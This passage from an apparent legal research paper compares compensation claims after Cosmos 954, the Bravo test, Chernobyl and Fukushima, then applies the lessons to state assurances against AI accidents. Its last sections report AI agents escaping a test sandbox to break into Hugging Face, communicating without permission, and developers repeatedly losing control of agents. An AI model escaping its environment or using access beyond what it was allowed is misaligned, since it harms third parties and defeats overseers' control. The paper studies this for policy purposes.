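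Terekhov also relied on the UN principles on nuclear power in space, which governments were completing when he wrote. Under these principles, compensation "shall include" justified expenses for search, recovery and clean-up. He reasoned that the drafters would not have needed this provision if the convention already covered such costs. That inference is weak, since drafters often write down a rule to settle a dispute about it, and this rule followed a well-known dispute. Canada had proposed in 1983 that states should pay these costs "in accordance with" the convention.

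He is right that the protocol does not confirm Canada's reading of the convention. But it does not call the payment ex gratia either, and it states that the money settles "the claim advanced by Canada", so it is more accurate to say that the two governments left the legal basis open. Pietkiewicz goes further and presumes that the convention's provisions "are dead", because the parties settled through diplomacy and never set up a commission. This is a poor argument, because under the convention, states must present their claims through diplomatic channels, and a commission is available only if talks fail.

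### The American payment to Japan

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected, and radioactive ash fell on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, outside the declared danger zone. Its 23 crew members developed burns and radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. Other boats had to destroy contaminated tuna, and the price of fish fell.

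No treaty made the United States liable, and the American law on claims against the government did not cover claims that arose abroad. The US Atomic Energy Commission thought it might be "politically desirable" to settle without deciding who was legally liable, according to a National Security Archive record of a 1954 meeting. Japan planned to pay the owners of more than 30 boats about two-thirds of their assessed losses and bill the United States, according to a newspaper report from that June in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. European governments also paid their own producers in 1986, but they did not bill Moscow.

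The American embassy in Tokyo first suggested $150,000. Japan replied that it had lost slightly more than $7 million. Only about $800,000 of this was direct damage, and the rest was lost profits, lower fish prices and government spending. Drumright reports in the State Department memorandum *Compensation for Japanese Injured in Bikini Incident* that the ambassador, John Allison, considered the problem "primarily political and not legal". Allison wanted authority to offer between $500,000 and $1 million.

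Kuboyama's death raised the price of a settlement. The Japanese foreign minister, Katsuo Okazaki, told American officials that autumn that he had once thought $1 million would be enough, but that accepting it now would bring down his government. McClurkin's *Bikini Compensation*, the American record of the meeting, shows that Okazaki worried about relations with the United States and wanted to settle before the Americans resumed testing. Walter Robertson, the senior American official present, wanted a fair settlement that would not set an unfortunate precedent. At the end of December the American government agreed to pay $2 million from its foreign aid programme. Robertson's memorandum, also titled *Bikini Compensation*, argued that Japan's new minority government was unlikely to accept less with an election due in March.

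The two governments negotiated the wording of the payment almost as carefully as the sum. The American draft described it as an "act of grace" made without reference to legal liability. Allison (1954) reported in a telegram to Washington that Japanese officials privately considered the United States legally liable but did not want to press the point. They asked him to remove the phrase "act of grace", and the embassy replied that it was essential. A later embassy telegram, State Department (1954), shows that Japan gave way and asked only to replace it with the Latin "ex gratia", because of how the English phrase translated into Japanese.

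In notes exchanged with the United States on 4 January 1955, Japan accepted $2 million in full settlement of all claims by itself and its citizens over the 1954 tests. *Compensation to the Japanese Government* (McCool, 1956) reproduces the texts. Japan could divide the money as it chose and gave about three-quarters to the tuna industry. The payment was more than twice the direct damage but only a little over a quarter of Japan's total estimate. The United States avoided admitting that it owed anything, while Japan obtained money for losses from missed sales and depressed prices, which a court might have considered too remote to compensate.

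### Comparison with Chernobyl

The three cases differed in several ways that could have affected whether anyone paid:

| | Cosmos 954 | Bravo test | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Space Liability Convention, binding on both states | None | None that made the Soviet state liable |
| Source of the harm | Admitted by Moscow | Admitted by Washington | Accident admitted, but Moscow denied causing the losses |
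| Claimants | Canada | Japan | At least a dozen possible claimants |
| Size of loss | C$14.0 million spent, C$6.0 million claimed | Just over $7 million by Japan's estimate | Over $230 million expected in payments by West Germany alone |
| Risk of a precedent | Low, because the treaty already contained the rule | Worried Washington, which insisted on an ex gratia payment | High for Moscow and for claimants with reactors or coal pollution |
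| Relations | Opposing alliances, poor during the talks | Close allies | Mixed, with neutral states, Western states and Soviet allies affected |
| Payment | C$3 million | $2 million | None |

In May 1986, lawyers already thought the treaty was the important difference. Edith Brown Weiss told the Los Angeles Times that the space convention had governed the satellite case and that no similar treaty covered the reactor. The treaty made Canada's task easier, but it was not essential, since Japan obtained payment without one.

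The number of possible claimants and the size of their losses may have mattered at least as much. Canada and Japan could each settle the whole matter with one agreement. A Soviet payment to West Germany in 1986 would have left possible claims by Sweden, Austria and Britain unsettled, and would have encouraged those countries to ask for the same. The payment to Canada was worth about US$2.5 million. Covering half of what West Germany expected to spend would have cost more than $115 million, about 46 times as much, for just one of the affected countries.

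Canada's claim was also unusually simple because it covered only the government's own spending on one search. Canada did not have to prove that anyone had fallen ill or justify a ban on food. Sweden could have made a similar claim in 1986 for the cost of its survey flights alone, though it would still have had no treaty on which to base it.

According to Schwartz and Berlin, two countries that expose each other to similar risks may both do better by bearing their own losses and saving the cost of litigation. This reason for not claiming compensation fits reactors better than satellites. Britain and West Germany ran reactors that could have contaminated other countries. Canada's satellites carried no reactors and Japan tested no nuclear weapons, so neither had much to fear from the liability rule it wanted the other side to accept.

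The governments that paid also wanted to continue the activity that had caused the harm. The United States planned more tests in the Pacific and needed Japan as an ally. The Soviet Union resumed launching reactor-powered radar satellites in April 1980, between the first and second rounds of talks with Canada, while Canada was pressing the United Nations for rules on such satellites. Both governments may have seen a modest payment as a way to reduce opposition. The American documents support this explanation for the payment to Japan, but it is only an inference for the Soviet payment.

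The payment to Canada weakens Britain's later explanation that it was unrealistic to expect the Soviet Union to pay. Moscow had paid a NATO member about half of what it claimed, while maintaining that the search had been unnecessary. But British ministers could reasonably have expected Moscow to refuse a claim that no treaty supported.

Several of these differences occurred together, so two cases are not enough to tell which of them decided the outcome. A state paid in both, so the cases also give no basis for estimating how often such claims succeed. Canada's claim is still the only one that any state has made under the space convention. When the American space station Skylab scattered debris over Australia in 1979, NASA's chief lawyer had already promised that the United States would pay for any damage. Nobody reported damage, and Australia made no claim.

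## Fukushima and the absence of claims against Japan

A state seeking compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident would have faced fewer legal obstacles than one seeking compensation for Chernobyl. Japan had accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and its own law made the plant's operator liable without proof of fault. Japan was also rich enough to pay. Still, no state claimed compensation. But the accident did very little measurable harm outside Japan, so the absence of claims is limited evidence about why states made none after Chernobyl.

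### Where the fallout went

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off the power supply to Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power station on Japan's Pacific coast. A tsunami then flooded its backup generators, and without cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted. Most of the radioactive releases occurred over the following week. UNSCEAR's *Levels and effects of radiation exposure due to the accident* puts the releases to the air at about 10 per cent of Chernobyl's for iodine-131 and 20 per cent for caesium-137. The prevailing winds blew most of this material out to sea, and about 80 per cent of the airborne caesium-137 fell on the North Pacific.

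More than 160,000 people had to leave their homes, according to the Reuters report *Fukushima radiation unlikely to raise cancer rates, U.N. experts say*. The authorities ordered the first evacuation on the evening of the earthquake, so no foreign government could complain that Japan had kept silent about the accident as the Soviet Union had.

Radioactive water also escaped directly into the Pacific, mainly from a trench outside reactor 2. UNSCEAR reports that caesium levels in the sea peaked at 1,000 to 10,000 times the highest level that Chernobyl caused in any sea. However, these releases were localised, and seawater diluted them as they spread.

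People in Fukushima Prefecture received 1 to 50 millisieverts in the first year, and people in neighbouring prefectures 0.1 to 10, according to estimates in *WHO Reports and UNSCEAR 2013 Report* (Japan's Ministry of the Environment, 2015). Outside Japan the average was below 0.01 millisieverts, according to the ministry's *Assessment of Public Exposure Doses*. The average Swede receives more than that in a day from natural and medical sources. Sweden's collective dose from Chernobyl works out at about 0.7 millisieverts per person over fifty years.

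If all 50 million South Koreans had received the full 0.01 millisieverts, their collective dose would have been 500 person-sieverts. Applying the risk factor used for Sweden would give 25 deaths, in a country where about 70,000 people died of cancer in 2011. The UN Information Service (2021) reported that UNSCEAR considers future radiation-related cancers unlikely to be discernible even among Fukushima residents, so a foreign government had no realistic prospect of proving harm to health.

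### Whether a state could have sued

Japan has accepted the International Court's compulsory jurisdiction since 1958. The terms that applied in March 2011 dated from 2007, when Japan added a condition to stop states from accepting the Court's jurisdiction merely to sue Japan, according to *ICJ and Japan*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In the current version, deposited by the Government of Japan (2015), the other state must also have accepted the Court's jurisdiction at least twelve months before it sues. Japan may change or withdraw its own acceptance with immediate effect, so it could do so while a state that had newly accepted jurisdiction waited out the twelve months.

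*Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (Centre for International Law, 2019) lists no declaration by China, South Korea, Russia or the United States, and none of them had one in 2011 either. South Korea and Russia may have had a reason unrelated to Fukushima for not making one. Japan has tried to bring its territorial disputes with both countries before the Court, and a general acceptance of jurisdiction could have let Japan do so unless they excluded those disputes.

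Australia had already used Japan's declaration to sue it in 2010 over whaling in the Antarctic. Japan argued that the Court had no jurisdiction, relying on a condition about maritime boundaries in Australia's declaration, which reciprocity allowed Japan to invoke. The judges rejected this argument unanimously and ruled against the whaling programme, according to the Court's press release *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). Japan complied, but in 2015 it excluded disputes about the living resources of the sea from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. Japan might now invoke that exclusion against a claim for contaminated fish, although the wording fits disputes over fishing better than disputes over pollution.

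Japan's neighbours could also bring claims under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which came into force in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. The convention requires its members to prevent pollution from spreading to other countries' waters, and lets them take most disputes about this to arbitration without the other side's further consent. Ireland used the convention's procedures against Britain in 2001 over a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield, but never obtained a ruling that Britain had polluted the sea.

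The table shows which countries could have sued Japan in March 2011 and whether they ran nuclear power stations. Countries that ran them might have been wary of setting a precedent.

| Country | International Court | Arbitration over sea pollution | Nuclear power stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | no | yes | yes |
| China | no | yes | yes |
| Russia | no | yes | yes |
| United States | no | no | yes |
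| Canada | yes | yes | yes |
| Philippines | yes | yes | none operating |
| Australia | yes | yes | no |
| New Zealand | yes | yes | no |

A claimant would also have had better evidence of carelessness than Western governments had in 1986, because the Soviet Union had kept its equivalent findings secret. Engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far more than the plant could withstand. In 2012 a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the regulators and the government.

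Due diligence was by then the settled standard, so this was a promising start for a claim. Japan could have made the argument that its Supreme Court accepted in 2022, when it held that the state did not have to compensate residents. The court reasoned that even if the government had ordered sea defences based on the best forecast, the much larger tsunami that came would probably have overwhelmed them. That ruling applied Japanese law and would not have bound an international tribunal. The lack of significant harm abroad was a more serious obstacle.

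### The discharge of April 2011

The strongest early protests were about the roughly 10,000 tonnes of weakly contaminated water that TEPCO deliberately discharged into the sea between 4 and 10 April 2011. South Korea complained that Japan had not consulted it, and its prime minister accused Japan of incompetence. China expressed concern and said it hoped Japan would comply with international law. The Japanese government admitted that it should have explained its decision to its neighbours more fully.

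This discharge would have been easier to attribute to Japan than the meltdowns, because it was deliberate and the government had approved it. But Japan had a good defence. TEPCO needed the tanks for the far more dangerous water in the trench outside reactor 2, and UNSCEAR confirms that moving that water helped to end the direct leak. By Japanese estimates, the discharged water contained about 150 billion becquerels of radioactivity, roughly one thirty-thousandth of what had already leaked from the trench. A tribunal might have criticised the short notice, but South Korea would have struggled to identify any loss that the discharge caused.

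### Import bans and the trade dispute

After the accident, 55 countries and territories protected themselves by restricting imports of Japanese food. An importing government could impose a ban at once, without proving that Japan had broken any rule, and most of the cost fell on Japanese producers.

In 2011, South Korea required extra tests on some foods if inspectors found traces of caesium or iodine. In 2012 it banned Pacific cod from five Japanese prefectures and Alaska pollock from one. In September 2013, after TEPCO had admitted that contaminated groundwater was still reaching the sea, it banned all fishery products from eight prefectures and extended the extra tests to fish and livestock products from the rest of Japan.

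Japan challenged these measures at the World Trade Organization (WTO). This was the only case between states to result from the accident, and it was against a neighbour that had taken precautions. The Soviet Union had also accused foreign authorities of overreacting, but it never had to defend that argument before a tribunal.

A WTO panel largely agreed with Japan in February 2018. It found that the 2011 and 2012 measures were no stricter than necessary when adopted, but that South Korea had kept them too long, and that most of the 2013 ban was unnecessary from the start. It also found that the measures discriminated against Japanese food, because samples from Japan were no more contaminated than food South Korea accepted from elsewhere.

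South Korea appealed, and the WTO Appellate Body's *Korea* (2019) reversed the findings on both necessity and discrimination. South Korea wanted to keep radioactivity in food as low as it reasonably could, as well as below a yearly dose of 1 millisievert, but the panel had concentrated on the dose limit. The panel had also relied on measurements of food without properly considering conditions in Japan that could contaminate food later, even though it had recognised that this risk was greater near the damaged plant.

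South Korea lost only on transparency. Its press release announced a ban on "all fishery products" without making clear that it covered some goods traders would classify differently. Its announcements of the extra tests left out the levels that would trigger them. The Appellate Body told South Korea to correct these failings, but the restrictions stayed in place.

This was less of a victory for precaution than it appeared, because the Appellate Body did not hold that the ban was justified. Japan complained that the Appellate Body had "failed to resolve the dispute" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Statement by Japan*, 2019). Japan also said that nobody disputed the panel's factual findings about the safety of Japanese food. This was an overstatement, because South Korea had challenged the panel's handling of the evidence and the Appellate Body did not need to decide the point.

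A future claimant could cite the ruling to show that a government may consider the risk of contamination as well as the level already in food. The ruling would not settle who should pay for the precaution. WTO rulings normally require a government to change an unlawful measure but do not compensate traders for past losses.

### The release of treated water since 2023

TEPCO has had to keep cooling the melted fuel with water, and groundwater seeps into the buildings. TEPCO filters most of the radioactive substances out of the contaminated water and stores it in tanks. The filters cannot remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, so TEPCO dilutes the water with seawater to below 1,500 becquerels of tritium per litre and pumps it into the Pacific. The World Health Organization's guideline for drinking water is 10,000 becquerels per litre.

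The IAEA concluded in July 2023 that the plan was consistent with international safety standards and would have a negligible effect on people and the environment. TEPCO began the first discharge on 24 August. By 18 September 2026 it had released about 181,000 tonnes in 23 rounds, according to People's Daily Online's *Japan releases nearly 8,000 tons of nuclear-tainted wastewater in 23rd ocean discharge* (2026). The 25th round, due to run from 26 October to 13 November, was to release 7,800 tonnes of water containing about 1.4 trillion becquerels of tritium, according to People's Daily Online's *Japan begins 25th release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater into ocean* (2026). That is roughly 180,000 becquerels per litre, so TEPCO had to dilute the water about 120-fold to reach its limit.

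South Korea came closest to a lawsuit. When Japan announced its plan to discharge the Fukushima water in April 2021, President Moon Jae-in told officials to consider taking it to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, including for an emergency order to stop the discharge. South Korea never filed a case. Moon's successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, wanted better relations with Japan, and in 2023 his government accepted that the plan met international standards. A South Korean environmental group sued TEPCO in Busan, but the court dismissed the case a week before the discharge began.

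China said in April 2021 that it reserved the right to respond further. This was vaguer than Britain's 1986 reservation, which expressly covered compensation. China banned all Japanese seafood on the day the discharge began. It agreed to a partial reopening in 2025 but suspended imports again that November, just after they had restarted, as Sputnik's *日媒：外交關係惡化衝擊經濟，“中國風險”再凸顯* (2026) reports, citing the Japanese news agency Kyodo.

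By then the seafood ban had become part of a wider dispute. On 7 November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had said that Japan might use force if China blockaded Taiwan. Johnson and Yoshida (2026) report in *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* that China also restricted rare earth exports to Japan and warned its tourists to stay away. A Chinese spokeswoman said that Japan had not supplied promised technical documents about its seafood, but also that the seafood would have no market in China after Takaichi's remarks.

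The two countries have continued to cooperate on monitoring. In February 2026, representatives of China, South Korea and Russia helped choose fish for testing at a port in Fukushima Prefecture. The IAEA reported in November that the results were consistent with its 2023 conclusions, according to AiSeek's *IAEA Publishes Additional Monitoring Results for ALPS-Treated Water in February 2026* (2026), a news summary. China would find it difficult to prove damage given these results, which came from samples it helped choose.

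South Korea still bans seafood from the eight prefectures. In June 2026 it was preparing to apply to join a twelve-country trade agreement that includes Japan. Japan planned to discuss the ban separately rather than make lifting it a condition, according to 凤凰网's *日媒：韩国将申请加入CPTPP，日本将予以支持* (2026), which also relies on Kyodo. In October President Lee Jae Myung postponed the application until at least 2027 to allow more discussion with farmers and fishermen, who fear cheaper imports (The Korea Times' *Lee orders Korea not apply for CPTPP membership this year* (2026)).

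### Compensation in Japan

Japan belonged to no nuclear liability convention in 2011, but a 1961 law made operators liable without fault and without limit. The law makes an exception for an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government decided that the tsunami did not qualify, so TEPCO had to pay. TEPCO's compulsory cover was only ¥120 billion (about $1.5 billion), and the government created a fund to keep the company solvent. By 2022 TEPCO had paid more than ¥10 trillion (over $90 billion) to evacuees, farmers, fishermen and businesses.

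The law did not confine compensation to victims in Japan. A foreign fish farmer with contaminated stock could in principle have claimed from TEPCO without waiting for his government to act. He would still have had to prove a loss, and losses from reduced sales to nervous shoppers outside Japan would have been hard to recover.

Foreign bans on Japanese seafood have continued to cost fishermen money. TEPCO compensates seafood businesses for losses caused by the discharge, including those from import bans. In August 2026 the head of the national fishing federation called government support "insufficient" and doubted whether the industry would ever recover its lost markets, according to Xinhua's *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026). Sea cucumbers were among the products whose prices had fallen.

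### The American sailors

The most persistent foreign claimants were American sailors who had served on the aircraft carrier *Ronald Reagan* and other ships that brought aid to the coast after the tsunami. They said the fallout had made them ill. They first sued TEPCO in California in December 2012, and hundreds more joined later. They also sued General Electric, which had designed the reactors, and wanted a fund of at least $1 billion for medical care.

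The plaintiffs would have had difficulty proving that radiation had made them ill. The US Department of Defense had estimated doses for about 70,000 people connected with it in Japan and judged them too low to cause illness. The courts never decided whether that was right. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the claims against General Electric and TEPCO on other grounds. It applied Japanese law to the claim against General Electric, and under that law only a plant's operator can be liable. It left the claim against TEPCO to the Japanese courts out of respect for Japan's compensation system.

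The American government did not take up the sailors' claims. Like the Austrian hunters in 1988, the sailors were sent by their own courts to the country where the accident had happened. Unlike the hunters, they could use a working compensation system there.

Japan joined the Convention on Supplementary Compensation in January 2015, which brought the treaty into force that April. Suttenberg notes that, like the older liability conventions, it sends claims to the courts of the country where the accident happens. Americans hurt by a future accident in Japan would therefore have to sue there. TEPCO argued that this rule barred the sailors' suit, but in 2017 the appeals court held that it applied only to accidents after the treaty took effect. China, South Korea and Russia have not joined, so their citizens gained no new treaty rights.

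### What Fukushima can and cannot test

South Korea and China could have taken Japan to arbitration over pollution of the sea, and South Korea considered legal action before dropping it, so the lack of a court cannot explain the absence of a claim. Doubt about payment cannot explain it either, since Japan was solvent and had obeyed the International Court of Justice's ruling on whaling. A forum and a debtor able to pay are evidently not enough to produce a claim, but they may still be necessary. West Germany's complaint in 1986 that it could not take Moscow to arbitration therefore remains a reasonable explanation for the absence of claims after Chernobyl.

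Fukushima gives the clearest support to the view that governments need a provable loss before they seek compensation. Australia, New Zealand and the Philippines could all have sued Japan in the International Court of Justice, and none had nuclear power stations that might expose it to similar claims later, but they had no damage to claim for.

China's conduct also counts against the idea that governments stay silent mainly to protect good relations. China was willing to cut off seafood, rare earths and tourism, all of which harmed relations with Japan far more than a diplomatic note would have, yet it asked for no compensation. A trade ban was quicker than a claim, China could tighten or relax it as it pleased, and it did not require China to produce evidence for others to judge.

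Fear of setting a precedent is a plausible reason why China and South Korea made no claim against Japan, but it is hard to separate from the lack of damage. Both countries discharge tritium from their own nuclear power stations. By Japanese figures, China's Qinshan plant released about 143 trillion becquerels of tritium into the sea in 2020, more than six times Fukushima's yearly limit of 22 trillion. China argues that water that has touched melted fuel is different, and a tribunal might accept the distinction. But a ruling that releasing tritium was unlawful in itself would also have applied to Qinshan.

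Foreign governments had few losses to cover after Fukushima, so the accident does not show whether compensating their own farmers reduces the pressure on governments to claim abroad. Nor does it show what South Korea would have done if the wind had blown west for a week and ruined its rice harvest. South Korea could then have pointed to a large loss, a solvent neighbour and published evidence of negligence, a combination that no government had after Chernobyl.

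## Whether assurances against AI accidents would be invoked

An assurance against AI accidents is a written promise by a state developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) to take responsibility for accidental harm its systems cause in other states. It could be part of a bargain in which other states agree not to build frontier AI. Those states would give up its military and economic advantages but remain exposed to its accidents, as Austria was exposed to Soviet fallout even though Austrian voters had rejected nuclear power. The promise would be worth little to them if no government ever invoked it, and the lack of claims after Chernobyl suggests this could happen.

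### Promises to states that do not build frontier AI

Existing proposals mostly offer these states something other than redress. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, suggests that sharing AI resources and technology could persuade them to join. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses "sovereignty guarantees", in which a leading state promises that its AI development will not threaten other states' security, for example by producing technology that undermines their nuclear deterrents. The aim is to remove any reason for a pre-emptive attack on the leading state while letting it keep most of the benefits of AI.

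A sovereignty guarantee is probably the closest published idea to an assurance against accidents, but it covers only what a government chooses to do with AI. A government could keep that promise while one of its companies lost control of a system that then shut down hospitals abroad, and the guarantee would not settle who should pay. Legal scholars have written about payment, but mainly as a question of general law or insurance, not as something a state could offer in return for restraint.

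### Recent work on state duties and compensation

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might threaten human life. It bases this on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which says that states should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a potentially irreversible harm. The UN's Human Rights Committee requires states to guard against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, including threats from private companies, and a state can break this duty even if nobody dies. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that states can be responsible for significant environmental damage to people abroad when the activity began on their territory. A state that violates the right to life must provide redress. The paper adds that developers who go ahead without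 being able to predict what a system will do should bear more responsibility because of this.

Druzin and colleagues' argument would give a claimant a rule without a new treaty, but it is weakest against the states most likely to cause an accident. The United States has ratified the main human rights covenant but maintains that it does not apply outside American territory. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues turn to human rights law partly because it has its own courts and monitoring bodies, and a claimant might struggle to find another tribunal that would apply the precautionary principle. However, no human rights court can hear a case against the United States or China.

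Other writers are more cautious. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop AI agents, systems that act without continuous human oversight. It adds that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that states usually answer only for foreseeable harm. EJIL: Talk!'s *A general obligation of due diligence in international law?* (2024) discusses the dispute over whether states have such a duty for all activities, including those online. The International Court of Justice has confirmed the duty for environmental harm, but an AI system that wipes a foreign bank's records does not cause that kind of harm.

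Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, makes the most detailed comparison with other compensation schemes, covering those for vaccines, financial crises, nuclear accidents and pollution. Tran thinks AI will probably need a mixture of liability without fault, shared funds and channelling liability to one party. But public funds may cover the losses of companies that keep their profits. Channelling suits a large power company better than a start-up that has adapted someone else's model, and compulsory insurance could shut out poorer countries. Tran does not propose a specific institution and expects rivalry between the United States and China to obstruct agreement. *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) did propose a state-backed compensation scheme that would not require proof of fault, but for companies testing AI under a regulator's supervision.

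The most concrete plan is for a single country. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes making developers liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Like a reactor operator, the developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault and up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Trout defends the limit because a company can't pay more than it has. If the limit is well above that amount and insurance covers the difference, victims recover more than they would from an uninsured company with unlimited liability. Insurance also makes developers pay for risk before an accident, which matters because the most successful companies may be those that most underestimate the danger.

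*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also treats civil nuclear power as the closest model for frontier AI. Neither proposal gives a foreign government a claim against the developer's home state. An assurance could add such a claim and have the state guarantee whatever the developer and its insurers did not pay.

### Whether a weaker state would claim

A pessimistic reading of the nuclear record is that victims do not claim against powerful states, so a written assurance would make no difference. Britain reserved its right to claim but never did so, even though it was a nuclear power with a seat on the UN Security Council. A small country that relies on American AI would seem even less likely to confront the United States.

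But neither the Soviet Union nor Japan had promised to pay compensation, so Chernobyl and Fukushima do not show what happens when a state has made such a promise. Cosmos 954 is a closer comparison, because the Soviet Union had accepted liability for its satellites in writing, and Canada did claim compensation.

The evidence therefore better fits a narrower version of the pessimistic reading, that governments are reluctant to claim when they must first persuade the other side that it owes anything. An assurance would remove the need to persuade. The broader reading does not explain how Japan obtained money from the United States without a treaty, even while depending on it for defence.

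Canada's claim is still only one case, and an easy one in some respects. Canada was allied to the other superpower and did not depend on Soviet technology. It claimed C$6 million for a search that had already ended. A country that had given up frontier AI might have no comparable ally and might need to claim billions during a continuing crisis.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first prominent accident of this kind, in July 2026, led to investigations and a lawsuit but produced little evidence about claims between states. AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and service credentials, according to *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement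 and was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company would not take legal action for the time being (eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). Instead he asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence (The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*). He did not present the sum as an estimate of his company's loss.

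Two members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then investigated on OpenAI's premises. They found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating without permission between 7 and 13 July, according to one investigator's summary (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

American states put more pressure on OpenAI. On 3 August fifteen of them demanded more openness from the company, saying its model had entered several computer networks, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public. It wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone's Associated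 Press report, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that the company had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The European Commission asked OpenAI for information in October. It also questioned Anthropic, a rival developer whose model had attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission wanted to know whether the incidents had affected any organisations in the European Union. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. The EU's AI law exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether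 it covers accidents during testing.

None of these steps was a claim against the United States, and the reports of them mention no state that had made one or reserved its rights. The main known victim, Hugging Face, was an American company, so the United States would have been claiming against itself. The company's French founders would not have helped France to claim, because the International Court held in *Barcelona Traction* that the right to claim for a company normally belongs to the country where it is incorporated, not to the country of its shareholders.

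The European response also suggests why a government might not bother with an interstate claim. In 1986 West Germany could not fine the operator of Chernobyl, which did no business there. The European Commission can fine an AI developer that sells in Europe, and like the countries that banned imports after Fukushima, it can act alone, without Washington's consent. But a fine does not compensate victims, and a country with a small market has less influence over a developer than the European Union does.

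### An AI accident and the four requirements

If a similar accident stopped card payments in a country with no frontier developers, its government would first have to identify a rule that the United States had broken. The Soviet Union ran its own reactor, but OpenAI is a private company, so the claimant would have to show that the American government had failed to supervise it properly. Proof that OpenAI was careless would help but would not be enough. An accident with a military system would be easier to attribute to a state. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* examines states' responsibility for such systems, including for failures during development.

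Foreseeability will be easier to prove after July 2026. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by eNCA, thinks proving that a similar accident could have been anticipated "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". A government that has seen one company lose control of its agents cannot easily claim to be surprised by a second case.

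The claimant would then need a court or tribunal with jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a state would be no better placed to sue them there than it was to sue the Soviet Union in 1986. Foreign victims could, however, sue an American developer in American courts, because a private company cannot plead state immunity. This is an improvement on Chernobyl, but the law is unsettled, and American lawyers disagree about whether a developer should be liable whenever its agent escapes or only if the developer was negligent. Suing abroad is also hard for individuals. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but the claim did not go ahead.

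Tracing an AI accident to its source could be much harder than it was after Chernobyl, when Swedish analysts had their own air filters. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions but did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It did not learn that OpenAI was responsible until OpenAI disclosed it, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have found out. The problem is worse with models that anyone can download, because even the original developer may not know who was running one.

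Private developers also hold most of the evidence. METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact their report, though they said they had noted any redaction important to their conclusions, according to the opening of the report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). California had legal powers and still complains that it received little. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. The European Commission's AI Office also found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).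 A foreign government without California's legal powers would probably obtain less.

Immediate losses would be the easiest to value. If card payments stop for two days, shops and banks can compare their takings with an ordinary week, much as a West German farmer could count the milk he poured away. The cost of hiring outside experts should also be recoverable. A government that disconnected its hospitals from an unaffected service as a precaution would face the argument the Soviet Union made after Chernobyl, that it had caused its own loss.

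Delayed harm is more like the cancers from Chernobyl, whose number Sweden could estimate without being able to identify the individual cases. Tran's examples include biased automated decisions and a gradual loss of reliable information. Such harm has many causes and no clear starting date, so a claimant would struggle to show how much of it came from one developer's system. A time limit on claims might also expire before anyone noticed the harm. An assurance is therefore likely to be useful mainly for sudden accidents.

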